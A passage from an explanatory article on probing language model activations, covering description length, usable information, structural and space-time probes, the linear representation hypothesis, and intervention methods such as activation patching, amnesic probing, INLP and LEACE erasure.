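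| Labels sent | Cost with model A | Cost with model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 bits | 10 × 1 = 10 bits |
| 11 to 40 | 30 × 0.32 = 9.7 bits | 30 × 1 = 30 bits |
| 41 to 100 | 60 × 0.07 = 4.4 bits | 60 × 0.32 = 19.3 bits |
| Total | 24.1 bits | 59.3 bits |

Probes trained on all 100 labels might be equally accurate on the two models, but the description length would still show that the property is easier to extract from model A. Voita and Titov also use a variational version, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights along with the labels, so a complicated probe requires more bits.

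Voita and Titov applied both versions of the description-length measure to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using a large probe with two hidden layers. At ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5 per cent on the real tags and 91.9 per cent on the random ones. The online description lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent against 93.7), but the real tags still had a much shorter description (173 kilobits against 302). The two versions gave similar results, and the description length changed little when Voita and Titov varied the size of the probe.

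Description length and selectivity can still rank layers differently. The real tags took 96 kilobits at ELMo's first layer and 115 at its second, so by this measure parts of speech are easier to extract from the first, but selectivity was higher at the second. The likely reason is that making words easy to identify lowers a layer's selectivity but shortens its description length, since the probe can infer a part of speech from the word's identity. *Pareto Probing* (2020) instead proposes reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity across a range of probes, because a researcher can easily get a good result on either accuracy or complexity alone.

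Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information itself. They measure what an observer with limited abilities could learn from the activations. If V is the set of predictors available to the observer, the usable information that activations X provide about a property Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve without the activations, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates usable information with an encrypted text, which a reader without the key can't use until it is decrypted. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

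In the earlier example of a non-linear probe, the positive examples are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the negative ones are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and all four are equally common. Without the activations, the best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each label, which gives a loss of 1 bit. If V contains only logistic regression, the best prediction with the activations is also 0.5, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If V includes small neural networks, the loss can fall to practically 0, and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

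Now suppose the next layer adds a third number, the product of the first two. The positive examples become (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the negative ones (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). A linear probe with the score 1 − 2a₁ − 2a₂ + 4a₃ gives 1 for both positive examples and −1 for both negative ones. Logistic regression can therefore bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0 by scaling up the weights, and the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. The data-processing inequality still holds because the layer has added no information about the sentence. The layer has made existing information usable by a linear probe, as the later layers did in Alain and Bengio's experiments.

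Whether a representation encodes a property then has a non-trivial answer, as long as the researcher specifies V, the family of predictors allowed to extract it. The mathematics does not determine which V to choose. Transformer layers apply matrices to the residual stream, which is an argument for linear predictors. But the feed-forward part then applies a non-linear function, so the model may still be able to use information that a linear probe can't extract.

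### Correlated features

None of these measures can distinguish a probe that has found the intended property from one that has found something correlated with it. For example, a researcher might build a dataset for a truth probe by copying true statements from an encyclopedia and making up an equal number of false ones. If, as a result, 80 per cent of the true statements but only 20 per cent of the false ones are longer than ten words, a probe that detects only length will be right 80 per cent of the time. The same can happen with topic if most of the true statements are about geography and most of the false ones about medicine.

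The majority-class baseline here is 50 per cent, so 80 per cent looks good. If the researcher shuffles the labels as a control, accuracy falls to about 50 per cent, because length doesn't predict random labels, and the resulting selectivity of 30 points appears healthy. The description length would also be short, since a rule based on length is simple. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property, but this example shows why that inference is unsafe.

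The best solution is to match the statements for length and topic, which would bring a probe that relies on length down to 50 per cent accuracy. If the data can't be changed, the researcher can measure how much information the activations add to the known feature. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a version of usable information for this purpose. In the example, knowing whether a statement is long reduces the uncertainty about its truth from 1 bit to 0.72. If a probe given both length and activations leaves 0.70 bits of uncertainty, the activations add only 0.02 bits. If it leaves 0.20, they add 0.52.

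A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular correlation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The experimenters therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position, so that position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the control probes, by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have detected something besides position.

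These methods only deal with correlations the researcher has thought of. A probe that relies on an unnoticed correlation may work well until the data change, as has happened with some deception probes.

### Reconstructing activations from known features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, handle several correlated features at once by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe takes in known features of the text and predicts the activations. It is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and its error is the unexplained variance,

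UV = squared prediction error / total squared variation of the activations.

A UV of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the features do no better than always predicting the average activation. The researcher fits the probe with all the features, then removes one and fits it again. The rise in UV measures what that feature contributes beyond the others. In the truth example, suppose UV is 0.60 with truth, length and topic, 0.65 without length, and still 0.60 without truth. Truth would then explain nothing about the activations that length and topic do not, even if an ordinary probe could predict the truth labels with 80 per cent accuracy.

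Shen and colleagues used this method to test whether BERT represents grammar or only the words from which a probe can infer it. They described each word by its fastText vector and by grammatical features such as part of speech and depth in the sentence's structure. Removing the fastText vectors raised UV the most, but removing the grammatical features also raised it, so BERT's activations vary with grammar in ways that these word vectors do not explain. However, the fastText vectors are only a stand-in for words, and other features that correlate with grammar could account for some of the effect.

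In speech models, an encoding probe can give quite different results from an ordinary one. In wav2vec2, a model trained on recorded speech, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, at the best layer for each. These figures are not comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. When Shen and colleagues reconstructed the activations, the speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model to recognise speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still detect speech sounds to some extent, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. UV was close to 1 without speaker identity.

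The size of a contribution partly depends on how many numbers describe the feature. In wav2vec2, compressing the fastText vectors from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to 57 per cent of its original size. Shen and colleagues therefore trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than rankings of different features. An encoding probe also can't show what the model uses, because a feature that explains very little of the variation could still have a large effect on the output.

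### What a low score shows

A low probe score rarely shows that the information is absent from the activations. If Pimentel and colleagues are right, the activations for a whole sentence contain all the information that the text determines. The activations at a single token are an exception, because they contain no information about later tokens beyond what can be predicted from the text so far.

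A low score usually means that a particular probe could not extract the property from particular activations with the training data it had. The model may encode the property in a non-linear form. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word depends on, accuracy rose from 89.0 per cent with their simplest probe to 93.9 per cent with a probe that had two hidden layers. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong layer, token or pooling rule. Kramár and colleagues' results with mean pooling on long texts are an example. If even a model trained directly on the text does badly, the labels may be unreliable or the text may not determine the property.

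Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. Their networks picked up even properties that were useless for the task, so failing to find a property is more surprising than finding one. A negative result is most convincing when the same kind of probe, trained on the same number of examples, finds similar properties in the same model, and when larger probes and probes on other layers also fail to find the missing one. The researcher can then reasonably conclude that the property is not easy to extract from the activations tested.

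## What probes have found about language and the world

Early probing work focused on grammar, where linguists had already labelled thousands of sentences by hand. Later studies looked for facts about the world, such as where a city lies or when a song came out. Linear probes have worked well in both areas, and researchers have tried to explain why.

### Parse trees

A part-of-speech probe labels single words, but grammar also links words to each other. Linguists draw these links as a dependency tree, in which the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for such trees in the activations of ELMo and BERT. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains the idea with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store"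 stands next to "was" but is four links away from it in the tree, while "chef", the subject of "was", is only one link away.

The structural probe is a matrix B that maps each word's activation h to a new point, chosen so that

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j.

The left side is the squared distance between the two new points. Squared distances suit trees because every link can have its own perpendicular direction. If three words in a chain land at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the squared distance is 1 between neighbours and 2 between the two ends, as in the tree. Training adjusts B to reduce the average gap between the two sides over all pairs of words in sentences that linguists have parsed. For a new sentence, the researcher connects the words using the links with the smallest total distance and counts how many true links this recovers.

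On newspaper sentences, the probe recovered 82.5 per cent of the links from layer 15 of BERT-large and 77.0 per cent from ELMo's first layer. Linking each word to the next gets 48.9 per cent right. The probe recovered 59.8 per cent from an untrained LSTM layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, so training made far more difference here than for parts of speech. The matrix B needed only 64 to 128 output dimensions to reach full accuracy, although BERT-large's activations have 1,024. Hewitt and Manning concluded that the models' activations contain entire parse trees.

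Other researchers questioned how much the structural probe's success depended on squared distances. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the probe with a simple parser of the same size. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, and 11.1 percentage points more in English, although the structural probe tended to do better on a second measure. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) describes a probe that used BERT's attention weights and ordinary word vectors instead of its activations, and got 77 per cent of links right. That score is only roughly comparable, because this probe also had to predict the direction of each link. Since trees can be recovered from BERT in several ways, the structural probe's success doesn't show that BERT stores them as squared distances.

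*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on BERT-large and on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are about twenty times its size. The probes again recovered links much more accurately than simple baselines did, but they were biased towards linking words that were close together. In sentences like "The cat quickly and silently walks", having three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For very deeply nested links, the trained probe did no better than distances between the raw activations. A noun just before the verb could also mislead the probe, especially if it had the same grammatical number as the subject.

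These results support the conclusion that structural probes recover short, shallow links well, which is narrower than Hewitt and Manning's conclusion. The models may still encode the distant links in a form that the probe can't extract. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that distances alone don't give the type and direction of a link, such as which word is the subject of which verb. It proposes a polar probe, which uses angles to recover both. In Diego-Simón and colleagues' tests, the polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores structural probes separately on each of 42 types of link, because an overall average can hide failures on some types.

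It is also unclear how far the probes depend on meaning. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested them on sentences with invented words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which keep the grammar but remove most of the meaning. According to Diego-Simón and colleagues, the probes did not generalise to such sentences. Yet in their own tests, the predictability of the words made little difference. The two findings are compatible if invented words are harder for the probes than familiar words in unlikely places.

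### The order of the layers

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, investigated where in BERT different kinds of linguistic information become available. They trained a series of probes for each task. The first probe used only the word embeddings, the next also used layer 1, and so on up to layer 24 of BERT-large. If Δ_l is the improvement in score from adding layer l, then

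expected layer = Σ l · Δ_l / Σ Δ_l.

For example, if layers 1, 2 and 3 add 6, 3 and 1 points, the expected layer is (6 + 6 + 3) / 10 = 1.5.

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" found that, going up through the layers of BERT-large, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependency links, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The title refers to older language software, which processed text in much the same sequence. The smaller BERT-base showed the same general order.

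This order is an average over many sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT-base's lower layers classified Toronto as a city. They classified it as an organisation, the sports team, only after higher layers had made clear that it was the object of "smoked". The layer numbers also depend on the measure. Most of the improvement in BERT-large came in layers 1 to 7, but a probe free to weight all the layers relied mainly on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think shortcuts solve many easy cases early. For instance, probes correctly classified 89 per cent of parts of speech from word embeddings alone.

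Later work on larger models supports part of this picture. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained their probes on layer 16 of 32 in both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B because earlier work had found dependency links easiest to read at that layer. That finding fits the idea that grammar is most accessible in the middle of a model, but it doesn't test the whole sequence from parts of speech to coreference.

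### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2 models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and used linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from it. They used the same method for places in the United States and New York City, and to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books were released, and when *New York Times* headlines were published.

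R² is the share of the variation that a probe explains, or 1 minus the unexplained variance defined earlier. These results are for Llama-2-70B on names not used in training. The non-linear probe has 256 hidden units.

| Dataset | R², linear probe | R², non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
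| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

A linear probe extracted the information almost as well as a non-linear one. Larger models gave better results, and R² rose through the first half of the layers before levelling off. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name worsened the results.

Simpler statistics also capture some of this geography. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered rough relative positions from word embeddings or from how often names occur together, but those studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

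A more serious problem is that a probe can produce a map even if the model has none. Suppose the activations contain a separate direction for each country that indicates only whether a place is in that country. Regression could then build a latitude probe by adding up these directions, each weighted by its country's latitude (about 46 for France and 27 for Egypt). The probe would put every French city at the same latitude and still get a high R² on the world dataset. The activations would encode which country each city is in, but the probe would have learned where the countries are from its training labels. The names themselves sometimes include a place's region. About a quarter of the places came with a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", where attention can carry it to the last token.

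To test this explanation, they left out one country at a time, trained the probe on the rest, and tested it on the missing country. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, and centuries, decades or years. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random predictions would have an average error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B the errors were:

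| Dataset | Region or period in the training data | Region or period left out |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The date probes' performance barely fell. The error on world places more than doubled but remained far below 0.5, so the probe can't have relied only on a separate, unrelated direction for each country. It tended to place a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that the model might instead have features for membership of places at several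 levels, such as continents and regions, which would also help to locate a missing country.

Even if the activations contain a map, the model may not use it. It could rely on memorised statements about two cities to answer which is further north. But Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose activity follows location or date. In Llama-2-7B, they fixed one such neuron at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book, which suggests that the neuron helps determine dates in such sentences. They only conjecture that the model has a fuller picture of the world and uses it for inference, and they cite models trained on the board game Othello as clearer evidence for this.

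### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers noticed linear structure in language models well before these experiments. Millière describes how, in the word embeddings of Word2Vec, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The step from "walk" to "walked" is also parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam". The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to a model's activations. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, state it as

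h = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n,

where h is an activation and each c is the vector for one of the concepts it encodes. Researchers use the name for at least three claims, which need different evidence.

One claim is that a linear probe can read a property, meaning that for some direction w, the value of w · h follows the property from text to text. The results on places and dates support this claim. Another claim is that moving an activation along some direction changes the model's behaviour as if the property had changed. Only an intervention can test this. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) credits Park and colleagues with clarifying how reading and intervention are related.

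The best direction for reading a property need not be the best one for changing it. Suppose a model stores plurality, z, along (1, 0) and topic, t, along (1, 1), so that

h = z(1, 0) + t(1, 1) = (z + t, t).

A probe with w = (1, −1) reads plurality perfectly, because (z + t) − t = z. But an experimenter has to add (1, 0) to raise z by 1 without changing t. Adding (1, −1) would raise z by 2 and lower t by 1. A probe can also read a direction that has almost no effect on behaviour, as at layer 24 in the sycophancy experiment.

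The strongest claim is that all features are linear, which usually means that each feature has a single direction and varies only in strength. A single counterexample can refute this, but no number of successful probes can prove it, because each probe tests for only one property.

### Circles and curves

In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are spaced evenly around a circle, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43), Friday at (−0.90, −0.43) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Going from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78), but going from Thursday to Friday means adding (0, −0.87), so no single vector moves every day to the next. A probe along (1, 0) would give Tuesday and Sunday the same score, and any other single direction would also project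 the circle onto a line.

Representing the days of the week as a circle contradicts the claim that every feature is a single direction. It is still consistent with the claim that probes can read features linearly, because two linear probes, one for each coordinate, recover the day exactly. It is also consistent with Zhang and McCoy's formula, which gives each concept a vector but doesn't restrict how the vectors are arranged, so Monday to Sunday could be seven vectors that happen to form a circle. But the formula would then leave out the order of the days, which a model could use to work out what day comes three days after Friday.

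Dates may have a similar structure. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalysed 29,503 of Gurnee and Tegmark's songs, films and books, again with Llama-2-7B. Its probe searched for various smooth functions of the release date, not only the year itself, that a linear map could predict from the activations. It found a curve through several dimensions. An ordinary regression on the year recovers only one projection of such a curve, however high its R². Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the model locates places and events by their nearest reference points at several scales, and that latitude and longitude are merely convenient for people.

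### Why linear probes work

Saurez and colleagues argue that linear probes work on transformers, despite the many non-linear steps in these models, because attention and the output layer read the residual stream through matrices, which are linear.

Suppose one of these matrices reads a feature, such as whether a text is about France, as a weighted sum w · h. If two texts have the same value for this feature, w · h must be equal for both, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information about France must then lie in a fixed part of the activation space, whatever else the text contains. Saurez and colleagues also argue that a feature with K possible values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, so a yes-or-no feature needs one and the days of the week need up to six, which is enough to arrange the days in a circle.

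The argument assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because the theorem covers only features that a linear readout can recover. The theorem doesn't show that a model must store every feature this way. Saurez and colleagues accept that features used through non-linear steps, such as the computation of attention weights, may not follow the rule.

They also offer experimental evidence. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on arithmetic with remainders often arrange numbers in circles. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with a small neural network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. In some runs with other random seeds, circles did appear and the linear probe succeeded. So a model with a non-linear output does not need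 the linear format, as their account predicts. The probe's 20 per cent is still far above the roughly 1 per cent expected from guessing among 97 answers, so the activations did contain some linearly readable information.

Their account also predicts that the activation for a word such as "France" points in the direction of the corresponding feature. They tested this by using the activations for class names as probes, without any training, to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3-8B, this identified the correct country out of five 83 per cent of the time and the correct emotion out of six 52 per cent of the time. In the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 38 per cent for countries and 17 per cent for emotions, which is no better than guessing for emotions. These scores are all for the best of many attention heads, so they are probably too high. The results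 show that a word and a description of the same thing often share a direction, but this could also result from training. Saurez and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues, who argue that predicting the next token by gradient descent favours linear representations.

Zhang and McCoy start from what a representation has to contain. A plain sum of concepts can't distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1, because both contain the same numbers. They propose that models combine each item, or filler, with its position or grammatical role:

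h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in f by every number in r to produce a grid. Suppose "keys" is (1, 2), "cabinet" is (3, 1), the role of subject is (1, 0) and the role of other noun is (0, 1). For "The keys to the cabinet", the sum is a grid with the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Taking the dot product of each row with the subject role gives 1 and 2, which is "keys". If the nouns swap roles, the same operation gives 3 and 1, which is "cabinet". The operation is linear, so if activations have this structure, a linear probe can identify which noun is the subject.

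To test this, Zhang and McCoy fitted such sums to the activations of trained networks. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, they replaced the internal state with the fitted sum, and the output was still correct 99.97 per cent of the time. They also used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For three language models with 8 to 20 billion weights, the sums explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in activations at the full stop. For models designed to produce sentence embeddings, they explained more than 90 per cent. Linear probes calculated directly from the fitted sums, without training on labels, worked about as well as ordinary probes.

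This explains how a probe can read "subject" and "object" separately from one activation, which Saurez and colleagues' argument doesn't cover. But all the sentences had the same structure, and Zhang and McCoy supplied the roles themselves. For ordinary text, nobody has a complete list of the roles a model might use.

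## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even if a probe can predict from Pythia-1b's activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the later layers may not use the direction the probe reads. Belinkov traces this problem to researchers training the probe after the model, which means the probe's score doesn't depend on what the model does with the activation. Ravichander and colleagues used control datasets to show that a network can keep information that is useless for its task, so testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention.

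### Erasing, steering and patching

In erasure, steering and activation patching, the researcher runs the model up to a chosen layer, replaces the activation a at a chosen token with an edited version a′, and then runs the remaining layers.

Erasure removes what a probe reads. The difference-of-means probe in the earlier example has w = (2, 1) and a threshold of 4, which is the score of the midpoint (1.5, 1). The edit is

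a′ = a − ((w · a − 4) / (w · w)) w.

The positive example (3, 2) scores 8, which is 4 above the threshold, and w · w is 5. Subtracting 4/5 of (2, 1) gives (1.4, 1.2), which scores 2 × 1.4 + 1.2 = 4. The other positive example becomes (1.6, 0.8), and the negative ones become (1.2, 1.6) and (1.8, 0.4). All four now score 4, so the probe can't separate the classes. Measuring from the midpoint matters because removing the whole component along w, measured from zero, would turn (3, 2) into (−0.2, 0.4), which scores 0. Both negative examples originally scored higher than 0, so the later layers might treat the text as strongly negative instead of neutral.

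Steering pushes the activation along a direction:

a′ = a + αw.

With α = 1, this moves the average negative activation, (0.5, 0.5), to the average positive one, (2.5, 1.5). If w stands for a plural subject and the model uses it, steering should make "are" more likely after "The key to the cabinet". With α = 10, the result would be (20.5, 10.5), which is far from all four examples, so a strange output would be little evidence of how the model normally works.

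Activation patching copies an activation from another run. The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The key to the cabinet" and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If D is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", then

share of the effect = (D_patched − D_singular) / (D_plural − D_singular).

If D is 3 for the plural sentence and −3 for the singular one, a patch that raises D from −3 to 1 has transferred 4/6, or 67 per cent, of the effect. Yao and colleagues' figure of 83 per cent for agreement in Pythia-1b is this kind of measurement.

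Repeating the experiment at every layer and token shows where the information travels. Copying the embedding of "keys" must have the full effect, because the sentences differ only there, and so must copying the final residual stream at "cabinet", because the model computes its prediction from that stream. The researcher looks between these two points for the layers where the effect moves from one token to the other, and for the attention heads that move it. The researcher must be able to change activations as well as read them, either on their own machine or through a remote service.

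A full patch copies everything stored at that place, including information that has nothing to do with the subject's number. A narrower version changes only the component along one direction:

a′ = a + ((w · b − w · a) / (w · w)) w,

where b is the saved activation. If a is (1, 0) and b is (3, 2), the result is (3.4, 1.2), which scores 8, just as b does. A full patch inserts an activation that the model has actually produced, but a patch along one direction can create one that it would never produce.

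### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether BERT needs the linguistic properties that probes find in it. BERT was originally trained to fill in hidden words. The researchers erased one property at a time from the activations that go into its word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the correct word.

Removing one direction is rarely enough to erase a property from real activations. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and continued until a new classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of the majority-class baseline. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because any large change to the activations could hurt the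 model's performance.

Before erasure, BERT correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the words it could see in the input.

| Property | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
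| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation across six properties between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction. A probe could identify the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the baseline, but erasing this information did not harm word prediction. Erasing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a high probe score does not guarantee that the model uses the information.

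The result for dependency links is weaker than it looks, because BERT-base's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the next layer. This brought accuracy back above its original level for most properties, but only to 73.8 per cent for dependency links, so the erasure must have removed other information too.

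The results also depend on the task. BERT can predict a visible word largely by copying it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, erasing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word from context.

Belinkov describes an earlier experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's internal states. The adjustment had little effect on general word prediction but improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test agreement. The researchers concluded that probes can identify features that the model uses. This differs from the later result but is compatible with it, because a model may use some decodable properties and ignore others.

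### What erasure can guarantee

INLP removes hundreds of directions and may still leave some of the property behind. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced a more precise method. It proved that if every class has the same average activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess under any convex loss function, such as the one used in logistic regression. It also proved the converse, that linear predictors can fail in this way only if the class averages are equal.

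One half of the proof relies on the loss being convex, which means a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss on the class's average activation. So if all classes have the same average activation, the predictor can't do better than a constant guess.

In the example with w = (2, 1), the edited positive and negative examples both average (1.5, 1), so removing a single direction was enough. For a property with two values, LEACE's formula reduces to

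a′ = a − ((d · Σ⁻¹(a − μ)) / (d · Σ⁻¹d)) d,

where d is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Without Σ⁻¹, this is the erasure formula given earlier. Including Σ⁻¹ keeps the average squared change to the activations as small as possible. On the four example points, the two formulas happen to give the same result.

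The guarantee doesn't cover non-linear predictors. All four edited points lie on one line, and their first coordinate is 1.4 or 1.6 for the positive examples and 1.2 or 1.8 for the negative ones, so the rule "between 1.3 and 1.7" separates them perfectly. A feed-forward layer in a transformer could compute such a rule. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee also doesn't stop a linear score from ranking examples better than chance. If the positive examples score 1, 1 and 1 and the negative ones 0, 0 and 3, both classes average 1, but a random positive example outscores a random negative one in six of nine cases, which is an AUROC of 0.67.

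LEACE erases information more precisely than INLP, and this changed the results of amnesic probing. In the *LEACE* experiments, Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE removed 17. With INLP, erasure appeared to do the most damage at layer 6. With LEACE, it had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, although probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers.

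They also erased information about parts of speech from every layer of several models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where a higher number means worse predictions. LLaMA-7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, but stayed at 0.69 when they removed random directions instead. Pythia-12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, and an older erasure method raised it to 4.69. This is good evidence that the models rely on linearly readable information about parts of speech, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Predicting tokens only from their overall frequency gives a loss of 2.66 on the same text. The edited Pythia-12B did worse than that, so the edit probably disrupted more than its knowledge of parts of speech.

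### When erasure removes the wrong thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that a probe may not isolate the property researchers want to erase. They prove that, under certain conditions, a probe will also use features correlated with the property, even if it could reach 100 per cent accuracy without them.

Suppose a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. The first number in its activations is positive for contradictions, and the second is positive if the text contains a negation such as "nobody". Two examples with a negation have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two without have (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The second number alone identifies negation perfectly. But a support vector machine, the kind of linear classifier that Elazar and colleagues used, chooses the dividing line that is farthest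 from the nearest example. That distance is 1 for a line based on the second number and 1.41 for a line based on the sum of both numbers, so the classifier chooses the weights w = (1, 1).

Erasing that direction turns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), so the model can no longer distinguish the first contradiction from the first non-contradiction. The other two examples become (−2, 2) and (2, −2), which still show whether the text contained a negation. The edit has therefore made the model worse at the task without fully removing the property. A second round of erasure would reduce all four activations to (0, 0).

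Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that did not use the property, because every training example had the same value for it, so erasing it should have made no difference. But when negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for erasure, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing. A researcher using amnesic probing would have taken this as proof that the classifier relied on negation. Removing random directions is not an adequate control, since it is unlikely to remove the same task features.

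In one experiment, the task was to detect number words, and the property to erase was sentence length, which the original classifier had ignored. Stopping the erasure early, when accuracy began to fall, left the classifier dependent on length. Changing a sentence's length then altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

LEACE, which doesn't train a probe, can't separate correlated properties either. If most texts with a negation are contradictions, the average activations of texts with and without negation will also differ in whatever encodes contradiction, and LEACE will remove part of it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a successor, SPLINCE, which keeps LEACE's guarantee while preserving the covariance between the activations and the labels of the main task. This helps when the researcher can name one task to protect, as with a contradiction classifier. A language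 model has to predict every kind of word, so it is less clear what to protect.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

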